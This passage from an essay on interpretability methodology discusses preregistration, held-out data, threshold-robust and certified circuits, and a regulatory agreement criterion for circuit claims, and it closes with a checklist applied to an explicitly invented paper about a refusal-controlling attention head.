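Results from the same model show why the final test needs data not used earlier. Removing the information had an estimated effect of 0.18% on the questions used to check the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but −0.06% on the test questions, with an interval that included zero.

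Freezing the layer meant the study could miss the layer where the model uses the information. The rule picks the layer where the information is easiest to read, which tends to be an early layer for something stated in the prompt, but the model might use the information much later. After the null result at layer 3, Eftekharizadeh chose not to try other layers, because a search that continues until some layer works will eventually find one by chance. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the tests did not establish that the explanations use the information.

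This drawback was partly avoidable. Researchers can choose a layer by the effect of intervening there, then test it on different questions. Arditi and colleagues did something similar with refusal directions, choosing them by their causal effect on one set of prompts and evaluating them on another. Eftekharizadeh's objection that this kind of choice would bias the later test holds if the same questions are used for both. With effects this small, choosing a layer this way would have needed more than the 40 development questions in Eftekharizadeh's study. The interventions on Qwen3-1.7B used only 200 of the 1,616 test questions, so the rest could be used for a newly registered test at another layer.

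The plan also made the text of the explanation the study's main measure, which turned out to be nearly useless because the interventions were usually too weak to change a single word. Eftekharizadeh noticed this before the final test and kept the text as the official main measure, but based the conclusions on the model's word probabilities. Checking that the interventions can change a measure is a good use of development data, and it should be done before registration.

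### Planned and unplanned results side by side

Researchers who preregister can still run unplanned analyses if they label them. Chen (2026) does this thoroughly in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The study examines a common way to grade explanations of autoencoder features, in which a language model reads the explanation and judges whether the marked words in sample texts fit it. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that checked only whether the middle word was marked, without using the explanation, scored 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule worked because the software had cut most of the positive examples so that the word that activated the feature most was in the middle.

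An appendix lists the registered tests with their decision rules and outcomes, including some that did not support the paper's concerns. One tested whether this flaw changes which features get the best scores, and the data did not show that it does. The appendix also records a planned analysis that was never run, several changes of procedure, and the unplanned analyses. In one unplanned analysis, 44 of 49 features scored lower on new texts without the flaw. Chen identifies which analyses were unplanned, so readers can give this result less weight than the result of a registered test.

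A registered test can also be too weak to detect a real flaw. When Chen tried the decision rule on artificial rankings, it reliably detected the flaw only when the flaw made up at least 70% of the mixture. The rule could therefore have missed a smaller distortion in the real rankings.

Critics of preregistration point out that a researcher can look at the data privately and write the plan afterwards. One of Chen's tests shows how a milder version can arise. Chen used 40 neurons to compare two models that grade explanations, then registered the main comparison on 400 neurons that included the first 40. Chen disclosed this and showed that the result held without those 40. But the registration files were not yet public when the paper appeared, so readers couldn't check the dates.

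Interpretability researchers can more easily see their results before registering a plan than medical researchers can. When doctors register a trial, the patients have usually not been treated yet, but an interpretability researcher can often download the model and the prompts and run the test in an afternoon. A public timestamp shows when the researcher filed the plan, but not whether they had already run the test. Mahale posted a dated plan in a public repository and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. This makes it harder to present any result as a surprise, though it can't rule out an earlier look. The best protection is to test on material that did not exist at registration, such as prompts that another team writes later or a model released afterwards.

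### Parts that survive a change of settings

Preregistration fixes one set of choices, but another team could have fixed different ones. Researchers who run several versions and get different answers need a way to report the spread. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps only the parts of a circuit that appear under every setting.

The method starts from a graph of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Researchers prune such graphs with two thresholds, one for features and one for the edges between them. Parekh prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and gives each edge $e$ a score:

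$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{\text{number of settings tried}}.$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the core circuit. Other edges that survive in at least half of the settings count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

The settings must not be nested. If three settings keep the top 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the edges common to all three are the top 10, and the other two settings add nothing. When Parekh used three nested settings on Gemma-2-2B, the core they shared matched the result of a single setting on all 50 prompts. With nine settings, some keeping few features but many edges and others the reverse, this happened on only 8 prompts.

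The choice of settings also affects how good the core looks. With five non-nested settings, the core had more influence than an equal number of random edges, drawn from those that at least one setting had kept, on only 20 of the 50 prompts. With nine settings, it did so on 37. Parekh also patched the core features on 20 prompts and found a much larger effect than for other features of similar influence. But the appendix lists this test among results for three settings, apparently the nested ones. If so, the test supports the strictest setting and does not show that agreement between settings identifies better parts.

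Parekh acknowledges that the scores measure stability only within the chosen settings. These settings also all start from the same graph, so none can recover a component that the graph lacks. Requiring all settings to agree can even remove a real mechanism. If a model has two interchangeable routes to a refusal, and half of the settings keep one route while the other half keep the other, the core will contain neither.

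### Parts that survive a change of prompts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the examples and keep the search method fixed. In their default procedure for image models, they delete each example with a probability of 60%, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if they are confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it, and exclude it if more than 95% would not. They treat any other component as undecided and also leave it out of the circuit.

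This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p$ is the probability of deleting an example and $\tau$ is the required share of the searches, the guarantee covers up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples. The default values give $r = 1$. To see why, suppose that somebody replaces one example. It is absent from about 60% of the searches, so replacing it can affect only the other 40%. A component that more than 95% of the searches selected will still be selected by more than 55%, which is a majority.

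Anani and colleagues state that such a change doesn't alter the decision about any certified component. But the formula alone guarantees only a majority, so a component could drop below 95% and become undecided. Protecting against five changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time, which works only with a large dataset.

The procedure also produced smaller circuits. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for indirect objects had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was just as accurate.

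The guarantee is stronger than anything in Parekh's method, but it covers only small changes, such as replacing one example in a collection of multiple-choice questions. Researchers often change much more, for example by making all the questions open-ended, which revealed the refusal signal in Epifantsev and colleagues' study. The guarantee also assumes that the search method stays the same. If the method can't detect a component, it will omit that component every time, and the procedure will certify the omission.

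### How many analyses agree

Mahale proposes a criterion for the claims themselves, meant for companies that have to document high-risk AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. The company lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that writes the claims. It then runs all the combinations and calculates the share that lead to the most common claim. The company may file that claim if the share is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate.

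In Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 small, the most common claim had a share of 41.1%, but even the most lenient tolerance Mahale considered required 80%. An advantage of this criterion is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct.

The list of settings can determine which claim wins. In Mahale's published counts, the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same early-layer claim. Excluding them would cut that claim's share to about 9%, and the claim of a sparse late-layer circuit would win with 44%. Neither claim would meet the criterion.

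Vague claims also pass more easily. Mahale's simplest wording, which allowed only two claims, reached 72.9% agreement. A wording that allowed only one claim would reach 100% without providing any information about the model. A regulator could guard against this by requiring more agreement than random circuits of the same size produce.

| Method | What varies | What a pass means | What stays fixed |
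|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus circuit (Parekh) | Pruning thresholds | Every threshold pair tried keeps the edge | Prompt, graph and feature dictionary |
| Certified circuit (Anani and colleagues) | Examples | The component keeps a majority after up to $r$ changes | Search method and its settings |
| Filing criterion (Mahale) | Seven kinds of setting, including metric and ablation | Enough of the listed analyses lead to the same claim | Model, task and code that writes the claim |

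Under any of these methods, searches can agree because they all miss the same components. All of Mahale's searches relied on gradient-based estimates, for example, so they could all miss a component that these estimates underrate. Adding more searches of the same type would make the result look more secure without making it more accurate. It is better to add a method that fails in different ways, such as exact patching on a sample of components, or a search over MLP blocks alongside one over heads.

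### Reviewing claims after publication

Researchers find some problems only after a paper is published. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can review a claim indefinitely. They could post comments on a single plot, replications, failed attempts and unfinished experiments. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the platform would warn anyone following the claim if one of those assumptions turned out to be false. Researchers would also use the platform to debate guidelines, which would remain open to revision.

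This could reduce a kind of selection bias that no single team can correct. Suppose ten teams look for a head that controls refusal, and only the one that finds something publishes. Even if that team reports its whole search, readers won't learn about the other nine. Some of this information exists but is hard to find. Lan and colleagues cite a forum comment by a researcher who rechecked the well-known circuit for indirect objects with a different test and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

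One objection is that the field is too young for standards. Suppose researchers had adopted a binding rule in 2022 to corrupt prompts by adding noise. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study, so the rule would have kept a worse method in use. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and easy to change, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last as the field develops.

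Their reply works well for rules about reporting, because a requirement to list every site searched will make sense whichever technique comes next. It works less well for rules about how to run an experiment, because the best kind of ablation or corruption could change while patching remains in use. The field could therefore adopt reporting rules now and leave the choice of method open.

The platform would also need users, and Lan and colleagues had not yet recruited them. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit, so Lan and colleagues suggest public profiles that record each person's reviews and replications. It is uncertain whether employers would value such a record.

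### A checklist for judging a published claim

Readers can check much of this themselves. Suppose that a paper has this abstract:

> We identify the attention head that makes an 8-billion-parameter chat model refuse harmful requests. Removing this head, in layer 14, cuts refusals from 96% to 52%.

The paper is invented, and so are the details in the table, which a reader might find in its methods section and appendix.

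| Question | What the paper reveals | What the authors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites did they search? | The 32 heads in layer 14 | Say so in the abstract |
| Which sites did they omit? | The other 31 layers, all MLP blocks and all combinations of heads | Name them as untested |
| How did they select the site? | They took the layer with the best probe, then the head with the largest effect | Describe both steps |
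| Did they select and measure on separate data? | No, they used the same 200 prompts | Measure again on new prompts |
| What null did they use? | One random head from another layer | Compare with all the other heads in layer 14 |
| Which alternatives did they try? | Replacing the head's output with its average had a smaller effect | Report both kinds of ablation |
| Does the wording fit the evidence? | It implies that this head alone causes refusal | Claim only the measured effect |

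After the new measurements, the abstract might read:

> We searched the 32 attention heads in layer 14 of an 8-billion-parameter chat model for heads that affect refusal. We chose this layer because a probe for harmful requests was most accurate there. On 200 new prompts, setting one head's output to zero cut refusals from 95% to 68%. Doing the same to any other head in the layer cut them by at most 9 percentage points. Replacing the first head's output with its average cut them by 12 points. We did not test other layers, MLP blocks or combinations of heads.

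Zeroing the head now has an effect of 27 points instead of 44, as expected if selection inflated the first estimate. Replacing the head's output with its average has a smaller effect, which suggests that some of the 27 points may come from using zeros. The head still stands out from the others in its layer, but readers can no longer conclude that it is the only part of the model behind refusal.
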